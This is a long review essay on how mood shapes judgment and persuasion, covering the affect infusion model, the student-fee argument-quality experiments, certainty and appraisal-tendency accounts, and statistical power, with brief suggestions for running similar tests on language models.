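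Nutt reviewed 24 experimental papers that had tested the model since 2000, and counted 21 of them as supporting it. One of the 21 found the opposite of what the model predicts. In that study, Robin Nabi primed 166 students with anger or fear and asked about drink-driving, a familiar topic, and gun violence, an unfamiliar one. The emotion influenced their views on drink-driving but not on gun violence. Nutt suggests that the students had debated drink-driving often enough to think about it substantively, but repeated opinions they had heard on gun violence. In another of the 21, new sales assistants served customers better after praise and worse after an insult, while experienced ones were unaffected, and familiarity was the reason. If familiarity can both prevent infusion and encourage it, neither result strongly supports the model.

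Forgas's own explanations have the same flexibility. He asked people to judge categories such as farmers and doctors, first alone and then in a group. Group discussion made happy people's judgments more extreme, but not sad people's. Forgas suggests that sad groups were less negative because they processed the question more carefully. In the same paper, he also uses more careful processing to explain why mood had a larger effect for mismatched couples. The cinema interviews are another example. The usual example of direct access is an opinion about a political leader, yet the interviews included questions about political leaders, and the answers overall followed the mood of the film.

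Forgas replies to this kind of objection that he measures processing separately from judgment. Reading times, decision times and later recall do not depend on whether a rating was favourable, so they can indicate the strategy without circularity. This is a fair reply for the experiments with odd characters, where people read for longer and showed a larger mood effect. It is also fair for Sedikides's study, because he named in advance the judgments that mood would not affect. It is weaker for many of the other studies, which inferred the strategy from the judgments.

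In 2002, several psychologists commenting on an article by Forgas were unconvinced. Nutt reports that Alice Isen doubted that decision times and recall show which strategy a person used, as did Leonard Martin and his colleagues. Schwarz, in *Where are the unique predictions?*, objected that Forgas tested predictions his theory shared with its rivals and neglected those that would distinguish it from them. *The what, when, and how of affective influences on interpersonal behavior* (2002) concluded that the evidence that affect influences behaviour was compelling, but that the evidence about the conditions and mechanisms of this influence was less so.

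An experiment that Forgas ran with Gordon Bower shows why reading and judgment times are hard to interpret. Happy and sad people read good and bad details about strangers and then judged the strangers, while a computer timed both steps. In 1991 Forgas reported that people spent longer reading details that matched their mood but were faster to make judgments that matched it, and he took both findings as signs of priming. In a later review of research on trust, he wrote that a bad mood slowed both reading and judging in the same experiment, and he took this as a sign of closer attention. The data could contain both patterns, but then a long reading time could mean either that a detail set off many associations or that the reader was being careful, and we can't tell which from the time alone.

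A better test would separate how open-ended the processing is from how long it takes. Researchers could ask people in different moods to evaluate the same odd character in two ways, either by forming their own impression or by applying a fixed scoring scheme that takes about as long. They could add a third judgment, on something about which people already have a settled opinion. If the model is right, mood should shift the impression and have little effect on the other two judgments. The researchers should compare the shifts in log-odds rather than in raw ratings. If the shift were the same in all three judgments, mood would be adding a fixed bias regardless of strategy. If it were as large for the scoring scheme as for the impression, and absent for the settled opinion, processing time rather than open-endedness would be responsible.

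The same test would work on a language model, with an emotional prompt or steering in place of a film. In thinking mode, researchers could also check whether the longer reasoning contains more recalled examples and interpretations that match the induced emotion, and whether the judgment moves back when they delete those passages, which they cannot do with a person's thoughts. A positive result would show that affect infusion can happen in a language model, but not that the model has a mood, because Forgas explains infusion under substantive processing by priming, which could occur without a mood.

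## Why good moods favour shortcuts and bad moods favour scrutiny

According to the affect infusion model, good moods encourage quick, heuristic processing and bad moods encourage more effortful processing, but the model does not explain why. Psychologists have proposed four main explanations and tested them mostly with persuasion experiments that vary people's mood and the quality of the arguments they hear. Happy people usually distinguish strong arguments from weak ones less than people in a sad or neutral mood do.

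### The argument-quality experiments

Bless, Bohner and colleagues (1990), in *Mood and Persuasion: A Cognitive Response Analysis*, ran two experiments with 162 female students. In the first, 87 students spent 15 minutes describing a pleasant or unpleasant event from their own lives, supposedly to help develop a questionnaire. In what they took for a separate study, they then heard a recording that argued for higher student fees with either strong or weak arguments. The researchers told some students that this study was about language comprehension. Schwarz, Bless and Bohner (1990), in *Mood and persuasion*, a review by three of the same researchers, give the results for those students:

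| Mood | Arguments | Approval of the increase (1 to 9) | Fee recommended (marks) | Share of thoughts that were favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | Strong | 4.6 | 51.11 | 0.14 |
| Happy | Weak | 4.7 | 56.43 | 0.16 |
| Sad | Strong | 5.4 | 54.00 | 0.31 |
| Sad | Weak | 3.0 | 48.75 | 0.06 |

Strong arguments raised approval by 2.4 points among sad students and made almost no difference among happy ones. Happy students approved less than sad students after strong arguments and more after weak ones. This is a crossover interaction, so neither a change of scale nor mood-congruent thoughts alone can explain it.

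The students later rated the arguments. Both happy and sad students gave the weak arguments about 3.5 out of 9 and the strong ones about 6.0. Happy students had therefore noticed the difference in quality but had not used it when forming their opinion of the fees. The equal ratings also count against the idea that a bad mood simply makes people harsher critics.

The moods in this experiment were mild. Happy students rated their mood 7.0 out of 9 and "sad" ones 6.1, which is still above the midpoint. The experiment also had no neutral-mood group, so it can't show whether happiness reduced scrutiny or sadness increased it. *Processing Deficits and the Mediation of Positive Affect in Persuasion* (Mackie and Worth, 1989) compared happy people with people in a neutral mood. When time was short, neutral readers responded to the quality of the arguments and happy ones did not, so happiness seems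 to cause at least part of the difference.

Gerd Bohner tried a similar design outside the laboratory, with 52 people using a public telephone in a German city. Half of them found a one-mark coin in the booth, which pretests had shown to improve people's mood. A woman working with Bohner then asked to make her call first. She told some people that her boss would be in his office for only another five minutes, and gave others no good reason. Among people who had found no coin, 92 per cent agreed when she gave the reason and 39 per cent when she did not. Among those who had found one, the figures were 75 and 50 per cent. Giving the reason raised the log-odds of agreeing by 2.9 without a coin and by 1.1 with one, so the difference in its effect does not come from percentages bunching near 100. But with so few people, this difference was not statistically significant.

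The four explanations make different predictions about what should restore a happy person's scrutiny:

| Explanation | What a good mood does | What should restore scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced capacity | Fills the mind with pleasant, irrelevant thoughts | More time |
| Mood protection | Makes people avoid anything that might spoil the mood | A message that is pleasant to think about |
| Feelings as information | Suggests that the situation is safe and needs no careful analysis | Another reason to be careful, or a reason to distrust the mood |
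| General knowledge | Leads people to trust what they already know | Details that their existing knowledge does not fit |

### Reduced capacity

People can hold and use only a limited amount of information at once. Pleasant memories may be more numerous and more closely linked than unpleasant ones, so a good mood might bring many of them to mind and leave less room for the arguments. But a bad mood might instead take up more capacity, because unpleasant events lead people to search for explanations. Schwarz and colleagues consider it an open question which mood takes up more.

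Mackie and Worth tested the capacity explanation by varying reading time. Participants read a message arguing for a position they disagreed with. Some had just long enough to read it once, while others could take as long as they liked. With unlimited time, happy people read for longer than neutral people and then distinguished strong from weak arguments just as well. Mackie and Worth repeated the result with a different mood induction and topic. They concluded that happy people were willing to process the message but needed more time, reasoning that people who didn't care would probably not have read for longer.

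Schwarz and colleagues suggest an alternative explanation. People told that they can take as long as they like and go over the message again may infer that the experimenter wants a considered response. If so, the instructions encouraged careful thought as well as allowing time for it.

In the 1990 experiment, the researchers told some of the students that the study was about evaluating arguments and explicitly asked them to pay attention to the arguments' quality. With these instructions, happy students recommended a fee of 53.98 marks after strong arguments and 47.78 after weak ones. The recording played at a fixed speed, so they could not have spent longer listening to it. Because an instruction cannot give people a capacity they lack, the happy students must have been able to weigh the arguments all along, but had been less inclined to do so unprompted.

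This evidence has two weaknesses. Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge that students who heard the instruction may have thought for longer after the recording ended, in which case extra time could still be part of the explanation. The instruction also left a difference between the moods. Sad students who heard it recommended 59.29 marks after strong arguments and 45.63 after weak ones. That gap of about 14 marks compares with 6 for happy students. Without the instruction, the gaps were about 5 for sad students and −5 for happy ones. The instruction seems to have made everyone more careful, and happy students started from a lower level. With only about ten students in each group, the remaining difference between the moods could be due to chance.

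A different kind of instruction gave mixed results. In a study by Innes and Ahrens, happy people who imagined having to lead a round-table discussion of the issue distinguished strong from weak arguments, but others who imagined having to present an appraisal of the message to a class did not. Nobody has explained why the two tasks had different effects.

In their second experiment, Bless and colleagues had some students do simple sums while listening to the arguments. The sums stopped sad students from being persuaded more by strong arguments than by weak ones, and made no difference to happy students. This confirms that weighing arguments takes mental capacity, and that happy students behaved much as distracted sad ones did. It does not show why happy students didn't weigh the arguments, because someone who lacks the capacity and someone who isn't trying will respond in the same way.

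Gasper and Spencer conclude that later research has cast substantial doubt on the capacity explanation, and that good moods may even increase capacity. But Mackie and Worth's reading times are still hard to reconcile with rival explanations, because people who see no need for scrutiny should not choose to read for longer.

### Protecting a good mood

Alice Isen and her colleagues suggested that happy people avoid mental effort because it might spoil their mood. Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed this into the hedonic contingency view. It holds that sad people have little reason to be selective, because almost anything they do is likely to make them feel better, while happy people learn to consider how an activity will make them feel, because most activities would lower their mood. On this view, happy people should examine a message closely if it is pleasant to think about. The early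 experiments could not test this, because they mostly used unwelcome messages, such as an argument for higher fees.

Wegener, Petty and Stephen Smith tested how mood affects scrutiny in 1995, using an essay about a university tuition plan. An uplifting version described the plan as an opportunity to pay less in return for optional part-time work. A depressing version described it as a burden that required students to work or else pay the higher fees charged to students from other states. Each version then gave either strong or weak arguments, which were the same in both versions. Happy students distinguished strong from weak arguments more when the essay was uplifting than when it was depressing, while sad students distinguished them in both versions.

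Wegener and colleagues had also told every reader beforehand that thinking carefully about the essay would make them feel happy, or sad. Handley and Lassiter (2002), in *Mood and Information Processing*, repeated the experiment with 346 students and gave this warning to only some of them. The table shows how many more points out of 9 the students gave the plan after strong arguments than after weak ones:

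| Mood and warning | Uplifting essay | Depressing essay |
|---|---|---|
| Happy, warned | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Happy, not warned | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Sad, warned | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Sad, not warned | 1.8 | 0.3 |

Happy students showed the predicted preference for the uplifting essay, although among those who had been warned it was statistically significant only in the thoughts they listed, not in their attitudes. Sad students who received no warning also responded to the arguments mainly when the essay was uplifting. This is a problem for the hedonic contingency view, and for any theory on which sadness makes people careful whatever they are reading. Handley and Lassiter propose that sad people look for pleasant material to repair their mood, much as happy people do to keep theirs.

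The experiment had no students in a neutral mood, so people may engage more with good news whatever their mood. Handley and Lassiter's other experiment gives some reason to think mood matters. Participants watched a video and marked each meaningful action they saw. Happy and sad viewers marked fewer actions in a neutral video than in a pleasant one, while viewers in a neutral mood marked about as many in both. However, we can learn little from these counts about how well people would tell good evidence from bad.

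Petty and Briñol (2015), in *Emotion and persuasion*, review two experiments that clarify when mood protection matters. Côté varied people's mood, their reason for reading, how they expected the message to make them feel and the strength of its arguments. People in an unpleasant mood scrutinised the message more than people in a pleasant mood, except when they were reading for enjoyment and expected to enjoy it. Ziegler and colleagues found that happy people scrutinised a message they disagreed with more than others did when it posed no threat to their mood, and less when the researchers made it threatening.

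Evidence from daily life gives less support to mood protection. Collins reports in *So You're in a Good Mood—Now What?* on a study that followed 28,000 people. Those in better moods were more likely to move on to things they disliked, and people tended to save entertaining activities for when they felt low. Choosing to do the washing-up differs from reading an argument carefully, but a strong wish to protect a good mood should have discouraged both.

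### A signal of safety or trouble

In Schwarz and Clore's account, people consult their feelings to decide what they think of something. The account extends to processing style because people may also treat their feelings as information about their situation. Bad feelings usually accompany a threat or the absence of something wanted, so people may take a bad mood as a sign that something is wrong. To solve a problem, people have to examine the situation closely and work out what caused it. Schwarz and colleagues therefore propose that a bad mood makes careful, analytic thinking easier to use, and that people then apply it to whatever comes next, even a recording about student fees. People may take a good mood as a sign that nothing needs fixing, so they can rely on shortcuts, take small risks and try unusual ideas, unless some other goal requires care.

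This explains why telling happy people to attend to the arguments works. If a good mood only indicates that effort is unnecessary, an experimenter's request is enough reason to make the effort. Schwarz and colleagues also predict that it should be easier to make happy people analytic than to make sad people careless, since ignoring a warning is riskier than taking unneeded precautions. The sums in the second experiment don't test this prediction, because they made analysis harder for sad students without changing how much they wanted to do it.

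If people use a mood as information, they should stop using it when they have reason to think it uninformative, for instance when they notice that the weather caused it. None of the other three explanations obviously predicts this. *Feelings as information*, a later statement of the theory, treats testing this prediction as essential and notes that many findings on mood remain ambiguous because researchers did not test it. The findings from the experiments on student fees are among these.

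Other feelings can have similar effects. Garcia-Marques and Mackie, in *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, made a message familiar to some people by repeating it in an unrelated task. Only those new to the message were persuaded more by strong arguments than by weak ones. People may take familiarity, like a good mood, as a sign that a situation needs no further attention. But they may instead see no point in analysing a message they have already heard.

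In a dissertation reporting three studies, Soldat argues that happy cues in the surroundings lead people to process information less systematically, and sad cues more systematically, without changing their mood. If that is right, a person does not need to feel happy to process a message as happy people do. This effect fits the idea that people use such cues as information, and would be hard to explain as the result of pleasant thoughts using up mental capacity or of people wanting to keep a good mood. Semantic priming may also explain it, if the idea of happiness brings carefree behaviour to mind.

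The theory cannot explain the effects of every unpleasant feeling by valence alone. In *Influences of Happy, Sad and Angry Moods*, angry people's attitudes depended most on the quality of the arguments and happy people's least, with sad people in between. Other researchers, however, have found that anger makes people less careful.

### General knowledge

Herbert Bless proposed that good moods lead people to rely on general knowledge, such as social categories and scripts (expectations about how familiar events usually unfold). The idea resembles the distinction he later drew with Fiedler between assimilative and accommodative processing. Neither idea depends on happy people having less capacity or making less effort.

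In 1996, Bless, Clore and colleagues played people recordings of everyday events such as a meal in a restaurant. Happy listeners relied more than sad listeners on their script for the event, and were more likely to say they recognised typical details, including some that the recording had not contained. They also did better on a second task they did while listening. Forgas draws on results of this kind to argue that happy people do not make less effort overall. The result also counts against the idea that good moods reduce processing capacity. Relying on the script may have let happy listeners put more effort into the second task. A defender of the mood-protection explanation could reply that happy listeners enjoyed the second task more than the story, but would still have to accept that these listeners were working hard at something.

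Gasper and Spencer describe an experiment by Bodenhausen and two colleagues in which happy and neutral people read about an alleged case of misconduct. Half the readers learned that the accused belonged to a stereotyped group. This information made happy readers, but not neutral ones, think the accused more likely to be guilty. The happy readers gave more weight to a category as well as overlooking details.

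A rule of fairness can serve as a shortcut, just as a category can. Researchers told participants that they had done 60 per cent of the work on a joint task and let them divide the pay. Gasper and Spencer report that 84 per cent of happy people and 90 per cent of neutral people split it equally, compared with 33 per cent of sad people, who more often divided it according to the work done. Here the sad people differed most from the neutral ones, whereas in Mackie and Worth's experiment the happy people did. Any theory of mood and processing also has to explain what people do in a neutral mood, which seems to vary with the task.

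The timing of a mood matters as well. In an experiment by Bless, Mackie and Schwarz (1991), some students entered a happy or sad mood before hearing the arguments about fees. Others heard the arguments in a neutral mood and became happy or sad only afterwards, before giving their opinion. Approval of the increase, out of 9, was as follows:

| Mood | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
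| Happy before the message | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Sad before the message | 4.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Happy before the judgment | 5.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Sad before the judgment | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

When the mood came after the message, happy students responded more to the quality of the arguments than sad students did. Bless and colleagues suspected that happy students recalled a simple summary, such as "those were good arguments", while sad students went back over the individual points, some of which were unconvincing.

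A second experiment tested this. After hearing the message in a neutral mood, some people rated the overall quality of the arguments, which gave them a summary. Others counted the arguments, which made them focus on the separate points. A comedy clip, a film about corking wine or a report on a summer camp for children with cancer then put them in a happy, neutral or sad mood. Among people with a summary, the gap between strong and weak arguments was 2.7 points in a happy mood, 2.2 in a neutral mood and 1.0 in a sad mood. Among those who had counted, it was −0.2, 1.1 and 1.0. Happy people therefore used a summary when they had one and made little use of the details when they did not, while sad people showed the same modest gap in both groups.

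This result is hard to explain by mood protection, because people became happy only after the message was over, when there was nothing unpleasant left to avoid reading. Happy people took a shortcut in both conditions, but it made them less sensitive to the evidence when they lacked a summary and more sensitive when they had one. A smaller difference between responses to strong and weak arguments is therefore a reliable sign of heuristic processing only if the shortcut doesn't depend on the quality of the arguments.

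If happy people rely on general knowledge, they should also be more easily swayed by simple cues, such as whether a speaker is an expert or how many people agree. Persuasion research provides only weak evidence for this. Mackie and Worth varied the speaker's expertise, and happy people relied on it slightly more than neutral people did, but the difference was only marginally significant. *Mood and Multiple Source Characteristics* concludes that persuasion research has shown that happy people make less effort, but not that they rely more on simple cues.

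In one experiment the cue affected sad people instead. Bohner and colleagues gave 64 people good or bad feedback on a made-up aptitude test to make them happy or sad. A woman then asked each of them to donate to a group supporting disabled students, either for wheelchair ramps (a strong argument) or for a separate library (a weak one). Her list of contributors had either 2 or 19 names. With the short list, 88 per cent of sad people donated for the ramps and 25 per cent for the library. With the long list, 88 per cent donated in each case. Among happy people, 75 to 100 per cent donated in every condition.

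Schwarz and colleagues suggest that the single argument gave sad people too little evidence, so they used the list as well. It is hard to tell how the happy people processed the evidence, because all of them donated with the short list. They may have ignored the evidence, or felt so generous that it could not affect their answer.

### The whole and the parts

A preference for general knowledge over details resembles a preference for the whole picture over its parts. Karen Gasper and Gerald Clore (2002) proposed that mood affects both, with happy people attending more to the overall shape of an image and sad people to its elements. In the usual task, people see a large triangle made of small squares and decide whether it looks more like a large triangle made of small triangles or a large square made of small squares. People who choose the large triangle are attending to the whole, and those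 who choose the large square are attending to the parts.

Neither answer is wrong, so the task measures what people tend to notice rather than what they are able to see. It also avoids a problem with the argument-quality experiments, where a happy person who does not distinguish strong from weak arguments could be inattentive, uninterested or agreeable. Choosing the large triangle suggests none of these. But choosing a shape is very different from evaluating an argument, and a person who prefers the whole is not necessarily bad at judging its parts.

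Gasper and Spencer cite several other studies showing that people in good moods use more abstract language, describe actions by why someone did them rather than how, and pay more attention to idealistic arguments than to practical ones. These findings fit the experiments on timing, in which happy people relied on their overall impression of the arguments and sad people on particular points. Other researchers attribute the difference in attention to how strongly a feeling drives someone towards a goal. On their account, amusement broadens attention and desire narrows it, although both are pleasant.

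## Exceptions to the valence rule

The experiments on student fees, and most others like them, compared happy people with sad people. Their results suggest the rule that pleasant feelings lead to heuristic processing and unpleasant ones to analytic processing. But happiness and sadness also differ in arousal, in how sure people feel about what is going on, and in what people want to do next. To find out which difference matters, researchers have compared emotions of the same valence, and have kept the mood constant while changing the task.

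### Anger and sadness

Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, so the valence rule predicts that both make people more careful. *Negative affect and social perception* (Bodenhausen, Sheppard and Kramer, 1994) compares them in three experiments. In one, angry participants made more stereotyped judgments than sad participants, who did not differ from people in a neutral mood. In the other two, participants considered arguments for unpopular positions, and angry people's agreement depended more on the credibility of the person arguing. Anger therefore increased reliance on easy cues such as stereotypes and a speaker's credibility.

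Anger does not always make people rely on stereotypes. Gasper and Spencer describe a game in which happy, angry and neutral people decided whether to shoot figures who might be armed, some of whom wore an Islamic headdress. Happy players tended to shoot more of the Muslim figures in particular, whereas angry players shot more of everyone. Only the happy players' behaviour suggests heuristic processing, because they gave a category cue more weight in the logistic rule, while the angry players had a higher bias b towards shooting.

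Sometimes an emotion affects judgments of a group because the emotion fits the stereotype of that group. In an experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues, disgust but not anger increased unconscious bias against gay people, and anger but not disgust increased it against Arabs. If the emotions had only made participants less careful, both emotions should have increased both biases.

### Certainty

Angry people usually feel sure about what happened and who caused it, while worried people are unsure what will happen. In *Judgment under Emotional Certainty and Uncertainty*, Tiedens and Linton proposed that this feeling of certainty carries over to unrelated tasks, so people who feel certain would examine evidence less closely than people who feel uncertain. In their first study, people who felt disgusted or happy, both emotions that involve certainty, were more certain about unrelated predictions.

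In another of their studies, participants wrote about past events that had made them angry or worried, then filled in an opinion survey that they took for a separate study. Angry participants relied more on the expertise of the source than worried ones did. *Feelings and Consumer Decision Making* (Han, Lerner and Keltner, 2006) reports that the feeling of certainty statistically accounted for part of the link between emotion and processing. Anger and worry are both unpleasant, activated states, so neither valence nor arousal easily explains the difference. The comparison of anger with sadness is less clear, because sad people are usually less activated.

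Tiedens and Linton also varied valence and certainty independently, and measured how far people relied on the quality of a message:

| Emotion | Valence | Certainty | Processing on the valence rule | Processing on the certainty account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Unpleasant | High | Analytic | Heuristic |
| Contentment | Pleasant | High | Heuristic | Heuristic |
| Worry | Unpleasant | Low | Analytic | Analytic |
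| Surprise | Pleasant | Low | Heuristic | Analytic |

Gasper and Spencer report that angry and contented people relied less on the quality of the message than worried and surprised people did, as the certainty account predicts. Sad people relied on it less when they felt certain and more when they felt uncertain. This comparison is the most informative because both groups felt the same emotion.

Certainty does not explain every result either. An experiment mentioned earlier found that angry people's attitudes depended more on the quality of the arguments than sad or happy people's did. Bodenhausen's results don't strictly contradict this finding, because he measured how much people used a speaker's credibility, and a person can use credibility and argument quality at once. But Tiedens and Linton measured reliance on the message itself, so their results do contradict it.

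### Appraisal tendencies

Emotions of the same valence differ in several ways, including certainty. Smith and Ellsworth asked people to recall emotional experiences and rate their appraisals, or interpretations, of the events behind them. They found that six dimensions best distinguished the emotions: certainty, pleasantness, attention, anticipated effort, control, and responsibility. Anger comes with a sense that other people are responsible, that individuals control events, and that the facts are clear. Fear comes with uncertainty and a sense that circumstances control events.

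Lerner and Keltner argued in *Beyond valence* (2000) that an emotion inclines people to appraise later events, even unrelated ones, as they appraised the event that caused it. They called this an appraisal tendency. It explains why angry people blame individuals for a new problem and sad people blame circumstances, as Keltner and two colleagues had found in 1993. Some participants in that research read emotional stories, while others arranged their faces, without realising it, into an angry or sad expression. The second method is useful because it involves no emotional text that could suggest the answer.

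Lerner and Keltner tested their idea by studying how people perceive risk. In an earlier experiment, from 1983, people who had read newspaper stories that put them in a bad mood gave higher estimates of how many people die from various causes. That result fits the valence rule, but Lerner and Keltner found that people prone to fear were pessimistic about future events and people prone to anger were optimistic. They did not induce either emotion, so other differences in personality might have contributed. Tak and colleagues cite meta-analyses with a similar pattern in gambling, where fear tends to reduce risk-taking and anger to increase it.

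These differences are in the content of people's beliefs about blame or danger. Lerner and Larissa Tiedens later extended the account to depth of processing, using the findings on certainty. Han and colleagues support the extension with a study of welfare policy. Sad participants recommended more welfare support than angry or neutral ones, but sad and angry participants' recommendations were indistinguishable when they had to keep something else in mind. Han and colleagues infer that the original difference came from how deeply people had thought. The result shows that the difference depended on having capacity to think, but not that sad people weighed the evidence better. According to the affect infusion model, longer thought would also give sadness more opportunity to bring sympathetic ideas to mind.

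The account limits which judgments an emotion can affect, a limit Han and colleagues call the matching constraint. Fear should influence judgments of risk, which involve certainty and control, but not judgments of fairness, which involve neither. The constraint makes predictions about the content of judgments easy to falsify. It is harder to apply to depth of processing, because people can be more or less certain about almost anything.

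An emotion can also continue after its appraisal tendencies stop. In one study, anger about a crime led people to recommend harsher punishment in unrelated cases, but only if the criminal had gone unpunished. In another, anger over an irrelevant event no longer predicted how much punishment people assigned when they knew they would be accountable for their decisions. So an experimenter who finds no effect of anger needs to know whether the anger was absent or was present but did not affect judgment.

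### Mood as input

The same mood can also have opposite effects depending on the question people are trying to answer. In *Mood as Input*, Martin, Ward and colleagues (1993) gave people in good and bad moods different rules for when to stop working. People in good moods stopped sooner than people in bad moods when told to stop at what seemed a good time, or when they felt like stopping, but later when told to stop once they no longer enjoyed the task.

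People use their mood to help decide whether to keep working. Someone in a good mood who asks "Have I done enough?" tends to feel that the work has gone well, and stops. Someone in the same mood who asks "Am I still enjoying this?" tends to feel that they are, and carries on. Someone in a bad mood tends to answer "no" to both questions, and so works longer when asking the first and stops sooner when asking the second.

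Most persuasion experiments set no stopping rule. A student listening to a recording for a researcher probably wants to pay enough attention to answer the questions, and on this account a good mood would make the student feel sooner that they had paid enough. Someone reading for pleasure would respond differently, which fits the exception Côté found for people reading for enjoyment. However, Martin and colleagues measured when people stopped, not how well they used the evidence.

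### Endorsing the current way of thinking

In *The affective control of thought* (2014), Huntsinger, Isbell and Clore deny that any mood has its own processing style. They propose that people use their feelings to judge whether to trust the way they are already thinking. *Affect-as-information about processing styles* similarly proposes that positive affect promotes whichever processing style is dominant at the time and negative affect inhibits it. On this account, happy people usually rely on categories and general impressions because that is how most people think most of the time. If something first leads people to attend to detail, happy people should do so more than sad people.

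*Positive Emotions*, a textbook chapter, describes a test that Hunsinger, Isbell and Clore published in 2012. Participants first completed a survey, which was pleasantly scented for half of them. The researchers assumed that noticing the scent would focus attention on details of the immediate surroundings, and that this focus would persist. Participants then wrote about a happy or sad experience and read about a woman called Carol, whom the researchers introduced as either an introverted librarian or an extraverted saleswoman. Both versions described the same 12 introverted acts, 12 extraverted acts and 15 unrelated ones.

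Participants rated Carol's extraversion and introversion, and the researchers subtracted one from the other. The table shows how much more extraverted Carol seemed as a saleswoman than as a librarian. The figures are approximate because they come from the study's graph.

| | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| No scent | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Scent | −1 | 3 |

Without the scent, happy people followed the stereotype and sad people did not, as the valence rule predicts. With the scent, the pattern reversed. *Positive Emotions* treats the two negative figures as showing no difference between the versions. A change of scale could not produce this reversal, and neither could a general tendency of happy people to see others as more outgoing, since that would raise the ratings of both Carols. But the evidence about Carol was balanced throughout, so the experiment shows how much people used the label, not how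 well they would have told strong evidence from weak.

Gasper and Spencer report similar reversals in attention to the whole or the parts of an image, in creative thought, and in the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. Anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary starting number on a later estimate, also reversed, but from the opposite starting point, since sad people show more of this bias than happy people. Bodenhausen, Gabriel and Lineberger (2000), in *Sadness and susceptibility to judgmental bias*, studied anchoring because a new explanation held that people think at length about whether the anchor could be right, which brings supporting facts to mind, so careful thought should increase the bias. In Huntsinger's experiments, sad people showed more anchoring than happy people when a heuristic way of thinking was active, and less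 when a systematic one was.

Herbert Bless and Axel Burger object that these experiments do not refute the general-knowledge explanation. Knowing how to do a task, including how to attend to its details, is prior knowledge, so happy people may still be relying on what they know. On this view, however, the general-knowledge explanation no longer makes its distinctive prediction that happy people neglect details, and the two accounts become hard to tell apart.

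The student-fees experiments partly test the newer account. According to that account, telling students to judge the quality of the arguments should have made analysis the active way of thinking, so happy students should have distinguished strong from weak arguments more than sad students did. They still distinguished them less. So did the happy people who had counted the arguments in the later experiment, although counting had drawn their attention to the separate points. The groups were small, and an explicit instruction may give everyone a reason to be careful whatever their mood. Still, these results suggest that making a strategy active does not always reverse the usual effect of mood.

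The newer account also risks circularity, as the affect infusion model does. Its supporters explain a missing mood effect by saying that no strategy was clearly active. If they can also infer the active strategy from the direction of an effect, no result can count against the account. The scent experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose the strategy in advance.

### How large and how reliable the effects are

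Gasper and Spencer cite a meta-analysis by Hullett (2005) as evidence that happy people respond less to the strength of arguments, and that this pattern changes when the persuasive message is pleasant. They also cite a dozen works in which happy moods increased reliance on stereotypes. We cannot tell from this list how many experiments found no effect, and some attempts to replicate related findings have failed. For example, Jundt and Hinsz (2002) did not replicate the effects of mood on anchoring or on the conjunction fallacy.

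The best pooled estimates concern creativity, which depends partly on how widely people search for ideas. Three meta-analyses compared induced positive moods with neutral ones and found small average advantages for positive moods of 0.30 and 0.32 standard deviations and a medium one of 0.52. Davis (2009), whose estimate was the largest, concluded that positive moods also increased creativity more than negative ones, but Baas and colleagues (2008) found no difference. Neither found a significant difference between negative and neutral moods. One reason may be that researchers pooled sadness, anger, fear and boredom, whose effects could cancel out. Fear alone had a small negative correlation with creativity (−0.12, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.22 to −0.02).

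Davis also found larger effects in studies with a cover story. If participants were only acting out what they thought the experimenter wanted, we would expect larger effects in studies without a cover story. Mood effects were largest when the mood was moderately intense, which is another reason to measure the strength of an induced mood.

Small samples make publication bias a serious concern. With two groups of ten people, about the size of the groups in the first student-fees experiment, a difference has to reach 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A true effect of 0.30 would produce a significant result about one time in ten, and the measured effect would then be at least three times the true one. If journals mostly published significant results, the early literature would contain many large effects even if the true ones were small.

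### Predictions that could fail

The accounts agree that sad people should usually be more sensitive to evidence than happy people, so confirming this does little to separate them. They differ about other comparisons. The table shows which group each account predicts will respond more to the strength of the evidence:

| Account | Happy or sad, ordinary conditions | Happy or sad, after a task that draws attention to detail | Angry or worried |
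|---|---|---|---|
| Valence rule | Sad | Sad | No difference |
| Certainty | Sad, if the sadness involves uncertainty | Sad, if the sadness involves uncertainty | Worried |
| Endorsing the current way of thinking | Sad | Happy | No difference, if only valence matters |

A guess about the direction of one comparison has a one in two chance of being right, while guesses about four independent comparisons have a one in sixteen chance of all being right. Correctly predicting a pattern across several emotions and instructions is therefore much stronger evidence than correctly predicting one comparison, but researchers have to fix the pattern in advance. They also need to measure every emotion that the induction might cause because, as Gasper and Spencer note, procedures meant to make people sad often make them anxious or disgusted too. Worry could then explain careful processing that researchers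 had attributed to sadness.

Reversals also have a statistical advantage. An experimenter comparing two moods needs about 350 people to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations four times out of five. Adding an instruction that is expected to completely reverse the effect takes no more people in total, because both halves of the experiment contribute to the interaction. If the instruction is only expected to make the effect disappear, the experimenter needs about 1,400.

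## Whether priming alone could change how a task is done

Bower's network does not obviously explain why sad people often respond more to the strength of the evidence than happy people do. The argument that such a change is a sign of something beyond priming has four steps:

1. Priming makes concepts related to the prime easier to use.
2. Priming therefore tilts answers towards the primed content. It does not change evidence sensitivity on a neutral task, meaning one whose subject has nothing to do with emotion.
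3. Induced emotion does change evidence sensitivity on neutral tasks.
4. So induced emotion involves something more than primed content.

The conclusion follows if premises 2 and 3 are true, but it leaves open what the "something more" is. It could be an affective state, distraction by extra text, a habit of care that the emotional material happened to trigger, or a performance by someone who knows how emotional people behave.

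### Words and moods as primes

Premise 1 is well supported for words. For example, people recognise "doctor" faster after "nurse". It is less clear that a mood primes anything. If sadness is a unit in Bower's network, sad people should recognise sad words faster, but *The Affective Regulation of Cognitive Priming* (Storbeck and Clore, 2008) cites several experiments in which they did not.

Sad people often recall sad things, but a review cited in *Feelings and Phenomenal Experiences* (Schwarz and Clore, 2007) suggests this may be because the procedures used to make them sad, such as the Velten statements, also put sad ideas in their minds. The problem is worse when a prompt is used to induce a mood in a language model, because the prompt consists entirely of words.

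### Sad news and unrelated risks

In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky published a test of whether mood works by association, having briefly described the research in *Affect and the Perception of Risk* (Tversky and Johnson, 1981). People read a newspaper-style story about one person's death, supposedly for a study of reporting. The stories were graphic but contained almost no information about how common such deaths were, and readers said they felt much more depressed than a control group did. They then estimated how many people die from various causes in an apparently unrelated questionnaire.

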